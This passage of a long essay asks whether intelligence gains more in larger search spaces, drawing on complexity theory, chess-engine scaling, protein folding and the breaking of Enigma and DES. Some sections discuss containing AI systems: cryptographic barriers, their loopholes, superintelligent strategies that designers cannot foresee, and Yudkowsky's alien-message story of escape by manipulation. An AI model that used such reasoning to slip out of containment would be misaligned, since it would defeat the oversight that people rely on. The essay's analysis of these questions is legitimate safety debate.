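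In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (April 2015), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied to an English version of the review. He agreed that exhaustive search would never find the monster. He wrote that this would settle the argument if the library had no structure, but then people couldn't write useful programs either. He added that William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, had relied on a hidden assumption of this kind to argue that Darwinian evolution was impossible. He stressed that Husfeldt hid nothing and admitted that there might be better methods than exhaustive search.

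Häggström expected P and NP to be different but didn't see why this should prevent anyone from finding a superintelligent program, since people can do a great deal without an efficient method for NP-complete problems, and engineers can take larger and better-chosen steps than evolution did. He also doubted that simulating a brain involves a combinatorial explosion. Husfeldt replied in the comments that he hadn't meant to claim that it does. But even if the effort grew only with the square of the number of neurons, his rough figures of a billion neurons and 100 updates a second would still require 100 billion ordinary computers. Another reader pointed out that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, which lowers the number to 100,000 computers on Husfeldt's other assumptions.

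Husfeldt's calculation refutes the idea that computers will find a superintelligence simply by trying programs, but researchers don't work this way. Evolution is weaker evidence than Häggström suggests, because people could only have asked the question on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence. Better evidence came later, when developers built the most capable AI systems of the past few years with the statistical methods that Husfeldt thought unlikely to succeed. Training such a system adjusts billions of numbers, and the training method calculates which direction to move each one to reduce the error. This is closer to opening a safe whose dials show "higher" or "lower" than one whose dials give no hints. These methods may still stop short of superintelligence, but the impossibility of exhaustive search is no reason to expect that.

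### Hardness instead of intelligence

Keith Adams (2026) wants people to stop basing arguments about AI on the word "intelligence". In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published in April on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, he argues that hardness, unlike intelligence, has a definition precise enough to prove theorems with, and that hardness results apply to every possible solver. He thinks anyone who calls for extreme measures, such as a ban on whole branches of research, should have to base the case on something at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

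Adams also suggests building barriers around AI systems in the same way that cryptographers protect messages, by making an attacker solve a hard problem. Even without such barriers, he expects machines to run into hard problems everywhere, just as people do.

Adams is right that vague talk of unlimited intelligence hides real limits, but he overstates the contrast between "intelligence" and "hardness". Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, for example, is precise enough for Hibbard to prove something about its bias. Its weakness is that its weights are chosen arbitrarily. Hardness is well defined, but the results Adams relies on mostly assume that P ≠ NP, or something stronger. It's also unclear why the burden of proof should fall on only one side. Complexity theory doesn't show whether an AI system could take over the world.

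### Which replies survive

Hardness results apply to people as much as to machines, so they can't show that machines won't surpass people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently. They would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than people's imperfect ones. Adams has no good answer to this, because the point holds even if every conjecture in complexity theory is true.

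Gwern also quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who expected that people working on computationally hard problems would never run out of work, because theorists had proved that some of these problems will always be hard for computers. Gwern objects that chess and Go are hard in this sense. Theorists have proved that the effort of playing perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, but Deep Blue only had to play well enough to beat Kasparov on a standard 64-square board.

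Most hardness results concern what a method can guarantee. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, they mainly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. Someone planning a particular route doesn't need a method that works on every problem of every size. Gwern reports that programs have found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

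Real problems also tend to have structure, which programs called SAT solvers exploit. Industry uses these solvers heavily, and engineers translate planning problems into satisfiability problems with millions of variables that the solvers can often handle in a reasonable time. In the roster example, suppose a solver puts Carla on the list, and one rule then requires Dev to work while another forbids it. After this one failed attempt, the solver adds a rule that Carla can't work, which eliminates half of all rosters.

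This reply holds for most practical problems, but not all. Standard SAT solvers reason in a way equivalent to resolution, so they still need exponentially many steps on large mutilated chessboards unless someone supplies a new concept such as colour. The reply is weakest for problems that someone has made hard on purpose, such as ciphers.

Accepting an approximate answer often helps too. By 2007, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. But a secret key that is nearly right is usually useless, and some problems are hard even to approximate. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee to find a group of points in a network, all directly linked to each other, that is even 1% as large as the largest such group.

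A much weaker reply is that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. Few researchers expect P to equal NP, and universal search shows that even a method that is efficient in the textbook sense may be useless in practice. Appealing to faster hardware works only for some problems. A thousandfold increase in speed lets you handle problems about 32 times larger if the effort grows as n², but only about ten elements larger if it grows as 2ⁿ. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* argued that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, despite many exceptions. That seems fair, especially for the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer.

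An agent can also avoid a hard problem by choosing a different one. In one of Gwern's examples, warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way around, so the owners put lines or barcodes on the floor. Spies similarly bug a computer or steal a key instead of breaking a cipher. For the same reason, Adams's barriers can hold an AI system only if there is no way through except solving the hard problem.

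## Does a larger space make intelligence worth more?

How much a smarter agent gains over a less intelligent one depends mainly on how the values of the available options are distributed and on what a searcher can learn about them. You can't tell either from the number of options. Some writers on AI nevertheless hold that the gain generally grows with the number of options. They draw this rule from cases like that of a spy who steals a key instead of breaking the cipher, and so has more options than the cipher's designer planned for. Board games also seem to confirm the rule.

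### From noughts and crosses to the real world

Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions (about 12 bits), and a careful child can learn never to lose. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions (148 bits) and Go about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ (566 bits). A genius has no advantage over the child at noughts and crosses but a large one at Go, where a top professional beats an average club player almost every time. The real world has more options than Go because it includes every Go board, so intelligence should be worth even more there.

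A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a blog post about handicap games against a computer, compared people in the real world to a four-year-old playing their third game of chess who keeps forgetting half the rules. On this view, a mind that played only somewhat better would have an enormous advantage.

Yudkowsky similarly describes planning, in *Optimization*, as hitting tiny targets in a huge search space, such as the winning moves among all the legal ones in chess. He developed the idea further on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if what they know about how the domain works doesn't let them easily show that an event is impossible or a goal unreachable.

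The entry ranks noughts and crosses between real players above Go as a purely logical game, because real players can do things that aren't moves. For chess, *Real is rich* lists annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while the opponent isn't looking. *Rich domain* also mentions an evolutionary program that was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead turned its transistors into a radio that picked up a regular signal from outside.

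The definition requires a rich space to be irregular as well as large, and Nim shows why. Two players take turns removing objects from heaps, as many as they like from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 99 objects each, there are 10²⁰⁰ positions, more than in Go. But in 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a simple rule for perfect play, which is to write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and try to leave an even number of ones in every column. A player who can follow this rule gains nothing from being more intelligent.

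*Real is rich* proposes assuming that nearly every superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being too resourceful for people to anticipate all its strategies. This assumption is sensible for designers of safeguards, who have to worry about every loophole, but it doesn't show that a good strategy exists. A prisoner may have no way out even though the guard can't list everything the prisoner might try.

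### *That Alien Message*

*Rich domain* uses Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* as its main example. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 32 bits and every 16,384 bits, and work out that it forms a grid. More grids follow, ten years apart.

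To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers show people only the first 32 rows of a grid and test whether the resulting theories predict the other 224. By the third grid, they have worked out much of the physics of a universe with five dimensions of space. The grids turn out to be pictures from aliens who think far more slowly than people do. The humans eventually get access to the aliens' internet and trick an alien into mixing some vials, which gives the humans control of nanotechnology in the aliens' world. The whole process takes half a billion human years, or three of the aliens' days.

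Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data can support only limited conclusions, because one more bit of observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. But he thinks people are so far from this limit that it hardly matters.

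This limit leaves out computation. Suppose a theory of physics takes 1,000 bits to write down. A thousand ideal bits of observation, far fewer than a single webcam frame contains, would pick it out from all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates of that length. But a searcher who had to test the candidates one by one would never reach it. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could generate, which he says would take infinite computing power. The people in his story manage with much less because he gave the aliens' universe simple laws.

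In 2023 the blogger titotal, who also wrote the chess post, objected that a video of an apple gives no reason to prefer general relativity. Newton's theory explains the fall just as well, and near the Earth's surface the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The objection shows that extra thought can add theories to the list without providing a way to choose between them. To choose, physicists needed other observations, such as the bending of starlight that they measured during the eclipse of 1919. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who conceded that Newton's theory might remain the favourite.

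The story makes a stronger case that more thought helps than that a larger space makes intelligence worth more. Its people spend ten years of a whole civilisation's work on each frame, and that much thinking could plausibly find patterns that a single physicist would miss. The story doesn't show how often real data contain such patterns.

### What a thousand times more search gains

Suppose a searcher draws options at random and keeps the best. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution, as people's heights roughly do, the best of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If men's heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men would be about 198 cm and the tallest of a million about 209 cm, so searching a thousand times as many men adds only 11 cm.

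The result is very different if the payoffs follow a power law with exponent 3. Payoffs ten times as large are a thousand (10³) times as rare, so taking a thousand times as many draws multiplies the expected best payoff by ten.

| How the payoffs are spread | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 99.9 | 99.9999 | 99.9999999 |
| Normally, average 175, standard deviation 7 | 198 | 209 | 218 |
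| Power law with exponent 3, lowest payoff 1 | 14 | 135 | 1,354 |

The calculation doesn't use the size of the space. Someone who can examine only 1,000 options expects the same result from a billion options as from 10¹⁰⁰, provided the payoffs are distributed in the same way. A larger space gives searchers who can examine more options more to search, but they gain little from the extra searching if the payoffs level off.

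Intelligence can also improve the options a searcher draws. If the values of options are normally distributed, someone whose average option is 1.6 standard deviations better can expect the best of 1,000 draws to be as good as the best of a million draws by others. Heuristics help in this way, and using one often takes less work than drawing a thousand times as many options.

People rarely know how payoffs are distributed in a real problem. A few start-ups and songs earn most of the money in their fields, while the best way to mow a lawn is not much better than the usual one. But very unequal payoffs don't make intelligence valuable if nobody can tell in advance which options are good, as in a lottery.

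Intelligence therefore helps little at two extremes. In a space small enough to exhaust, such as noughts and crosses, every careful searcher finds the best option. In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, no searcher has any clue to where the answer is. Intelligence is worth most in between, where the space is too large to exhaust but has structure that some searchers find and others miss. That advantage can shrink as knowledge spreads. Mathematicians had an advantage at Nim before the winning rule was published in 1901, but now anyone can look it up.

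### Playing strength and search effort in chess

The rules of chess stay the same while computers get faster, so chess shows what extra search is worth in a single large space. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a given gap in Elo always means the same expected score. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses chess to discuss whether an AI that improved itself would speed up or stall. The argument for stalling is that most search spaces are exponentially large, so each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount of performance. Chess programs fit this pattern, since exponentially more computing power gives roughly linear increases in how far ahead they look and in their Elo rating.

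Newer figures suggest even this is too generous at high levels. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network by having it play against itself for two and a half days. He then tested it against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, varying the number of searches the network made per move.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
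|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. At the two highest settings, the program also followed several lines of play at once. This saves time but makes the program play somewhat worse, which may explain part of the decline.

Tests of Stockfish itself show a similar decline. *Useful data*, a collection of results from the Stockfish project, reports that a program with eight times as much thinking time gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling, in games that normally allow each side about a minute. In ten-second games, two matches together suggest that the same increase gains about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a single formula based on the project's figures, which gives 99 points per doubling.

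These returns can look steeply diminishing when measured in Elo but fairly good when measured in games won. If doubling the effort adds 99 Elo points, the ratio of points scored to points conceded rises by 77%, which is nearly proportional to the extra effort. If it adds 41 Elo points, the ratio rises by only 27%. The value of a better move also depends on what is at stake in the game.

Draws probably explain much of the fall in returns. In the one-minute test, the program with more time won 561 games out of 1,000, drew 434 and lost 5. Most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a program close to perfect play would gain little from more intelligence, even though the space of 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions is far too large to search completely.

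Testers partly get around this by starting games from lopsided openings. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 with lopsided openings but only 72 points stronger with more balanced ones. The measured improvement was more than twice as large with the lopsided openings, although the size of the game was the same.

In chess, better programs have often been worth more than faster computers. Yudkowsky rates Deep Blue at about 2,700 and Deep Rybka 3, a program from about 2008, at 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 3,000 on an ordinary computer from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In more recent tests, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in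 one-minute games.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives computing power more credit, attributing to it half or more of the improvement in each of five fields, which are chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. That figure implicitly includes the changes people had to make to programs to use the extra power, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Computing power in these fields grew by 38% to 145% a year, so the improvements are evidence of steady progress from exponentially growing effort.

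Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers the returns to thinking. The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but people achieve far more than four times as much. *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He expects improving the design of minds to help more than making them larger or faster, and either of these to help more than adding more minds. The comparison with chimpanzees is less clear than it looks, because much of what people achieve comes from techniques that earlier generations found. But it does count against the idea that returns to intelligence must always be small in a large space.

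### Starting without a queen

Handicap games test how large a disadvantage a better player can overcome. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal estimated his chance of beating Stockfish in an even game at 1 in 1.3 million. He then played it with some of its pieces removed, and it couldn't reliably beat him without its queen. He took this as evidence against the assumption that a superintelligent AI would overcome any lack of resources.

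Readers replied that Stockfish plays as if its opponent were as good as itself, so it won't set a trap that only a weaker player would fall for. LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained against a model of strong human players, does much better. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a human needs a blitz rating of about 2,550 on the chess site Lichess to break even with LeelaQueenOdds when it starts without a queen, and about 3,200 when it starts without a knight. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, was rated 3,131.

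Knowing what mistakes people tend to make therefore made up for much of the loss of a queen, although the number of possible moves was the same. This undermines titotal's main result but doesn't show that a smarter player can overcome any handicap. His critics also pointed out that a real agent with few resources would look for allies or hide, which chess doesn't allow.

### Protein folding

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that proteins fold quickly even though they have too many possible shapes to search one by one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Many proteins fold in less than a second, although Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Even a chain of only 100 links, with three possible positions each, would take about 10²⁷ years to go through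 all its shapes at ten trillion a second.

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random and that interactions between nearby parts of the chain guide the folding. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a small energy penalty for each wrongly placed link is enough to reduce the folding time to a realistic level. These penalties act much like the clicks of Simon's safe. Evolution also favours chains that fold reliably. For arbitrary chains, finding the best fold is NP-complete even in some simplified models.

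Scientists took decades to learn to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2013 Yudkowsky still treated this as something a self-improving AI might achieve on its way to superintelligence, just before building nanotechnology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program with no general intelligence, predicted protein structures with accuracy close to that of experiments. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published.

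AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. The program also compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two links touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a matching change in the other, so the comparison shows which parts lie close together. The program refines one structure a few times instead of trying out vast numbers of them, so Levinthal's 10³⁰⁰ was a poor guide to how hard the prediction would be.

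By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug molecules. In 2025 researchers at MIT and elsewhere released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a drug binds to its target. Prediction remains harder for proteins without one fixed shape and for antibodies attached to their targets. At the 2024 contest, predictions for RNA, a related chain molecule, were much less accurate than those for proteins. These harder cases usually have fewer known structures to learn from or fewer clues from evolution, so the remaining difficulties seem to depend more on the available information than on the number of possible shapes.

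Protein folding still gives some support to the claim that intelligence is worth more in a larger space. Determining one protein's structure by experiment could take months or years, so a good method of prediction was extremely valuable. But it was valuable because the space of possible structures was too large to search exhaustively and also had patterns that were hard to find.

### Experiments, data and time

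AlphaFold couldn't have learned from structures that nobody had determined, and a predicted structure is only an early step towards a new drug. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. The marginal returns to pilots, for example, are low in an air force that has run out of planes.

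Amodei lists several factors that may limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals take time to grow, and particle physicists may have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Legal rules and people's habits also slow progress, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

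Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, three for thinking and seven for waiting on experiments and trials. If the thinking took no time, development would still take seven years, which is only 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the waiting to a year or less.

Amodei argues that intelligence can increasingly find ways around the other limits. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs have only small effects, which take large trials to detect. Covid vaccines, which worked well, reached the public within a year. He also thinks researchers miss discoveries they could already make. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people get too little out of what they already know, though one example can't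 show how common such missed opportunities are.

Critics disagree with Amodei from both sides. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued that AI company leaders overrate research as a source of economic growth. In their view, research also depends heavily on equipment and experiments, and AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that minds could physically run a million times as fast as human brains, fitting a year's thinking into 31 seconds. He applied this figure only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world, but he also expected an intelligent agent to look for ways to shorten the wait.

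Much of the disagreement is about how many experiments better thinking can replace. The best-of-N calculation suggests that it could replace a large share. A laboratory that tests ten compounds with normally distributed payoffs can expect the best to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If a better theory raises the average payoff of the compounds it tests by 1.5 standard deviations, ten tests do as well as 500 would have done before. Choosing the right options to test is therefore more valuable when experiments are expensive, because fewer can be tried.

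Clinical trials leave plenty of room for such gains, since about nine in ten drugs fail in them. If better selection raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. But if each trial still lasted seven years, the first of those drugs would not reach patients any sooner.

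## Codebreaking as looking for a needle in a haystack

Codebreaking is usually pictured as searching for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is the secret key and the haystack is the *key space*, the set of all possible keys. The post *book ciphers*, on the blog of a writing seminar about cryptography, compares sifting through an enciphered text to looking for a needle in a haystack. *Brute Force* (Curtin, 2005), a book on cracking a standard cipher by trying keys, has a chapter titled "Needle in a Haystack".

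The four ciphers in the table don't fit the haystack picture, which implies that testing a wrong key shows only that the key is wrong, and that a cipher with more keys is always harder to break. The times listed are averages for a billion machines that each test a billion keys a second.

| Cipher | Number of keys | In bits | Time to find the key by brute force | How people broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
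| Simple substitution | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 88.4 | 6.4 years | Counting letters by hand |
| Three-rotor Enigma | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 67.1 | 80 seconds | Guessed words and a machine that tested rotor settings |
| DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 56 | 0.04 seconds | Trying keys |
| AES-128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 5.4 trillion years | No practical attack known |

Simple substitution has about 2.5 million times as many keys as Enigma, yet newspaper readers solve it for fun, while breaking Enigma occupied thousands of people during the Second World War. The cipher machine that Alexander von Kryha invented in 1924 is a more extreme case. The mathematician Georg Hamel calculated that it had 4.57 × 10⁵⁰ keys, over a trillion times as many as AES-128, and concluded that only immortals could break it, but the American codebreaker William Friedman and his colleagues solved a test message in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

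### Letter counts against 26! keys

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout the message. A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on, which gives 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 keys, or 26! for short. In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, imagined an electronic device that tries one of these keys every microsecond. It would need about 6 trillion years on average. (Shannon's own figure is 3 trillion, because he took 26! to be half its actual value.)

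Nobody solves the cipher this way, because it disguises the letters without changing how often they occur. E makes up about 12% of ordinary English, so the letter that stands for E will make up about 12% of the ciphertext. Shannon sorted the alphabet into four frequency groups of two, nine, nine and six letters. In a message of 200 letters, few letters, if any, will fall outside their usual group. Counting the letters reduces the number of possible keys to 2! × 9! × 9! × 6!, or about 190 trillion. This is a reduction by a factor of 2 trillion, or 41 of the 88 bits.

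After the count, you can guess a single letter and check the guess against its neighbours and double letters, without knowing the rest of the key. A wrong guess eliminates every key that contains it. Shannon called the possibility of finding a key bit by bit "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems", and compared it with trying complete keys. If every test split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves, about 88 tests would be enough, while testing one complete key yields only about 10⁻²⁵ bits of information. Real tests don't split the keys so evenly, but the number of tests still depends on the number of bits in the key, not on the number of keys. The clicks helped Simon's burglar in the same way.

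### How the bombe set aside the plugboard

The German Enigma machine had a keyboard and a set of lamps, one for each letter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotating wheels with internal wiring, called *rotors*. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard to a lamp. The right-hand rotor moved one step with every key press, so the same letter usually lit a different lamp the next time.

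*The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019) attributes the Germans' misplaced confidence in the machine partly to its large key space. The operator chose three of five rotors and put them in order, which allowed 60 arrangements. Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, giving 60 × 26³, or 1,054,560, rotor settings (Baldwin, 2021).

The plugboard contributed far more. Ten cables joined 20 of the 26 letters in pairs and left the other six unconnected. Codes and Ciphers' *Counting the Possible Plugboard Settings* starts by giving each cable a different colour. The first can join any of 325 pairs of letters, the next any of the 276 pairs that remain, and so on. The colours don't affect the setting, so you divide the product by 10!, the number of ways to assign ten colours to ten cables. The result is 150,738,274,937,250 possible settings.

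Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, close to the 10²⁰ combinations of Simon's safe. This total leaves out the positions of the movable rings on the rotors, which determined when the next rotor turned. Including them would multiply the total by 676. The total also assumes that the codebreaker knows how the rotors are wired. *The Theoretically Possible Number of Enigma Configurations* (University of Regina, 2009) gives about 3 × 10¹¹⁴ configurations if every possible wiring is counted. Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring before the war, so the British never had to search that many.

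In *The Essential Turing* (2004), his edition of Turing's papers, Jack Copeland describes how the British attack started from a *crib*, a stretch of German that the codebreakers expected to find in a message. Weather stations often opened their messages with the German for "weather for the night", and one station reported every evening that it had lit its beacons as ordered.

Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, and the codebreakers used this to find where the crib belonged. They slid the crib along the ciphertext and rejected every position where a letter in the crib lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. A 25-letter crib in the wrong place passes this test by chance a little over a third of the time, so the test could leave more than one possible position.

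One of Turing's own examples is the 25-letter crib KEINEZUSAETZEZUMVORBERIQT, which means "no additions to preliminary report". If you move it one place to the right, its second letter falls on an E in the ciphertext, so that position is impossible. In the correct position, four of the 25 pairs of letters are:

| Place in the crib | 2 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German letter | E | E | E | I |
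| Enciphered letter | A | A | I | A |

If Enigma turned E into A at some setting, it also turned A into E at that setting. Suppose the plugboard swaps E with an unknown letter x and A with an unknown letter y. (A letter without a cable counts as its own partner.) At place 2 the rotors must turn x into y, because the lamp for A lights up. At place 5 they must turn y back into x. So if you send x through the rotors as they stood at place 2, then send the result through them as they stood at place 5, you get x again.

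Places 5, 23 and 10 form another loop, from E to A to I and back to E, and x has to return to itself on this loop too. Turing pointed out that such loops don't depend on how the Germans had wired the plugboard. Like colour in the mutilated chessboard problem, they let you ignore nearly everything about the arrangement. For each rotor setting, you need to consider only the 26 possible partners of E, instead of 150 trillion plugboards.

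At a wrong rotor setting, any particular x returns to itself on a given loop about once in 26 times. With three loops, about one wrong setting in 676 passes for at least one x, which leaves about 1,600 of the roughly one million settings. With four loops, about 60 are left. This fits Copeland's statement that Turing's original design generally needed a crib with at least three loops.

Turing's machine, the *bombe*, contained dozens of replicas of Enigma's rotors, which its operators connected in chains to match the loops. Turing also found a way to test all 26 possible partners for a letter together. Suppose you guess that E's partner is A, and a loop returns K. Then E would have to be connected to both A and K, which is impossible because each letter has only one partner. The machine feeds K back in as the next guess, then whatever K produces, and so on.

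With enough loops, this usually lights all 26 lamps at a wrong rotor setting, so every guess leads to a contradiction. At the right setting, current that enters at E's true partner returns only to that letter, so a correct first guess lights one lamp. If the first guess is wrong, the current can never reach the true partner, so usually the other 25 lamps light and that one stays dark. In either case the machine stops, and the odd lamp out gives E's probable partner.

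Rejecting the guess that a cable joins E and A rules out 4.6 trillion plugboard arrangements for that rotor setting. When all 26 lamps light, the test rules out all 150 trillion at once. Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman improved the test by adding a circuit called the *diagonal board*. It used the fact that if the plugboard turns E into K, it also turns K into E, so a conclusion about one letter could contradict a guess about another. This let the bombe work with fewer loops, or with none if the crib was long enough.

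The machine still had to step through the rotor settings one by one. Clerks then tried each setting where it stopped on a replica Enigma to see whether the rest of the message decrypted into German. The codebreakers also had to guess whether the middle rotor had moved during the crib, and each possibility took another run.

A 2025 ZME Science article on Enigma calls the bombes' work an automated "brute-force search". This is accurate for the rotors, which account for 20 of the 67 bits, but Turing and Welchman had dealt with the plugboard's 47 bits by reasoning. An earlier Polish machine, the *bomba*, took about two hours to try the 17,576 positions of one rotor arrangement. At that speed, a single machine would need five days to try all the rotor settings, but about two trillion years to try every combination of rotor and plugboard settings.

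The same article reports that an AI program on 2,000 cloud servers deciphered a four-rotor Enigma message in just under 13 minutes by judging how closely each attempt resembled German. Even for a three-rotor machine, each server would have had to test about 100 trillion settings a second to try them all in that time, so this program can't have relied on brute force alone either.

A larger key space makes some codebreaking methods less effective but not others. The Polish machine worked only when the plugboard left the relevant letters unchanged. This became less likely in January 1939, when the Germans increased the number of plugboard cables from between five and eight to between seven and ten. Going from eight cables to ten multiplies the number of plugboard arrangements by 14, but Turing's loops work just as well with ten.

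The method also depended on information that mathematics could not supply. Codebreakers could guess what a weather station would send only if they had already read many of its messages. For the German navy's Enigma, the British needed captured documents. When the authorities cancelled a plan to seize some in October 1940, Turing and a colleague complained to the head of the naval section, who wrote that they came to him "like undertakers cheated of a nice corpse". In March 1941 the crew of a British destroyer took a month's keys from a German trawler, and Turing's section used them to reconstruct the tables it was missing.

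### Two ciphers that have to be searched

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became an official American standard in 1977. It has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 2,200 times fewer than the basic count for Enigma, but nobody found an equally effective way to rule out most of them. In 1997 volunteers found a DES key by brute force, dividing the possible keys among their computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. The machine would have taken nine days to test every key, but it found the right one in 56 hours.

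In 1994 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui recovered a DES key without trying every key, by using slight statistical relations between messages and their encrypted versions. He needed about 2⁴³ blocks of known text, or 70 terabytes, all encrypted with the same key. A real attacker would rarely have that much, so brute force was more practical.

The standard measure of a cipher's strength is the number of steps the best known attack needs. In 2011 cryptographers published an attack on AES-128, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key, that takes about 2¹²⁶ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. This fourfold reduction makes no practical difference to a search that would take trillions of years. A quantum computer could at best reduce the number of steps to about the square root of the number of possible keys, which is still 2⁶⁴.

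A larger key space gives greater immunity to a brute-force attack, as the Open University teaches, but an attacker may have a better method than trying every key, even against a good cipher. People often generate keys from passwords, and Coastal Carolina University warns that attackers will then try combinations of dictionary words. Even if the cipher accepts 2¹²⁸ keys, there are only 2⁴⁴ possible keys when someone makes one from four words chosen from a list of 2,048. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second can try them all in 18 seconds.

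### How much text makes the key unique

A short ciphertext can have several plausible solutions, so decrypting it isn't like searching a haystack for a single needle that you'll recognise when you find it. Suppose you intercept QXMMR, a word encrypted with simple substitution. It could be HELLO, JELLY or HAPPY, and you can't work out which from the ciphertext alone.

Shannon worked through an example with the Caesar cipher, the simplest cipher of this kind, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and enciphered a passage starting in the middle of the word "increases". With three letters of ciphertext, four readings were still fairly probable. With four letters, two were left, and the wrong one seemed more likely, at 63% to 37%. With five letters, only the correct reading remained.

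The point at which one solution remains is the *unicity distance*. It exists because languages are redundant. A random string of letters contains log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits per letter, but Shannon estimated that about half of this is redundant in English. For instance, a U after a Q tells you nothing new. The redundancy is then about 2.3 bits per letter, which means that only about one in 2^(2.3N) strings of N letters reads like English. If you decipher a message with all 2⁸⁸·⁴ substitution keys, the number of wrong keys that still give readable English is roughly

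2⁸⁸·⁴ ÷ 2^(2.3N).

This falls below one at about 38 letters. In general,

unicity distance = size of the key in bits ÷ redundancy in bits per letter.

The result depends on the estimate of redundancy. The course notes *Information Theory* (2005) put English at about 2 bits of information per letter in longer passages, which would make the redundancy 2.7 bits and the distance 33 letters.

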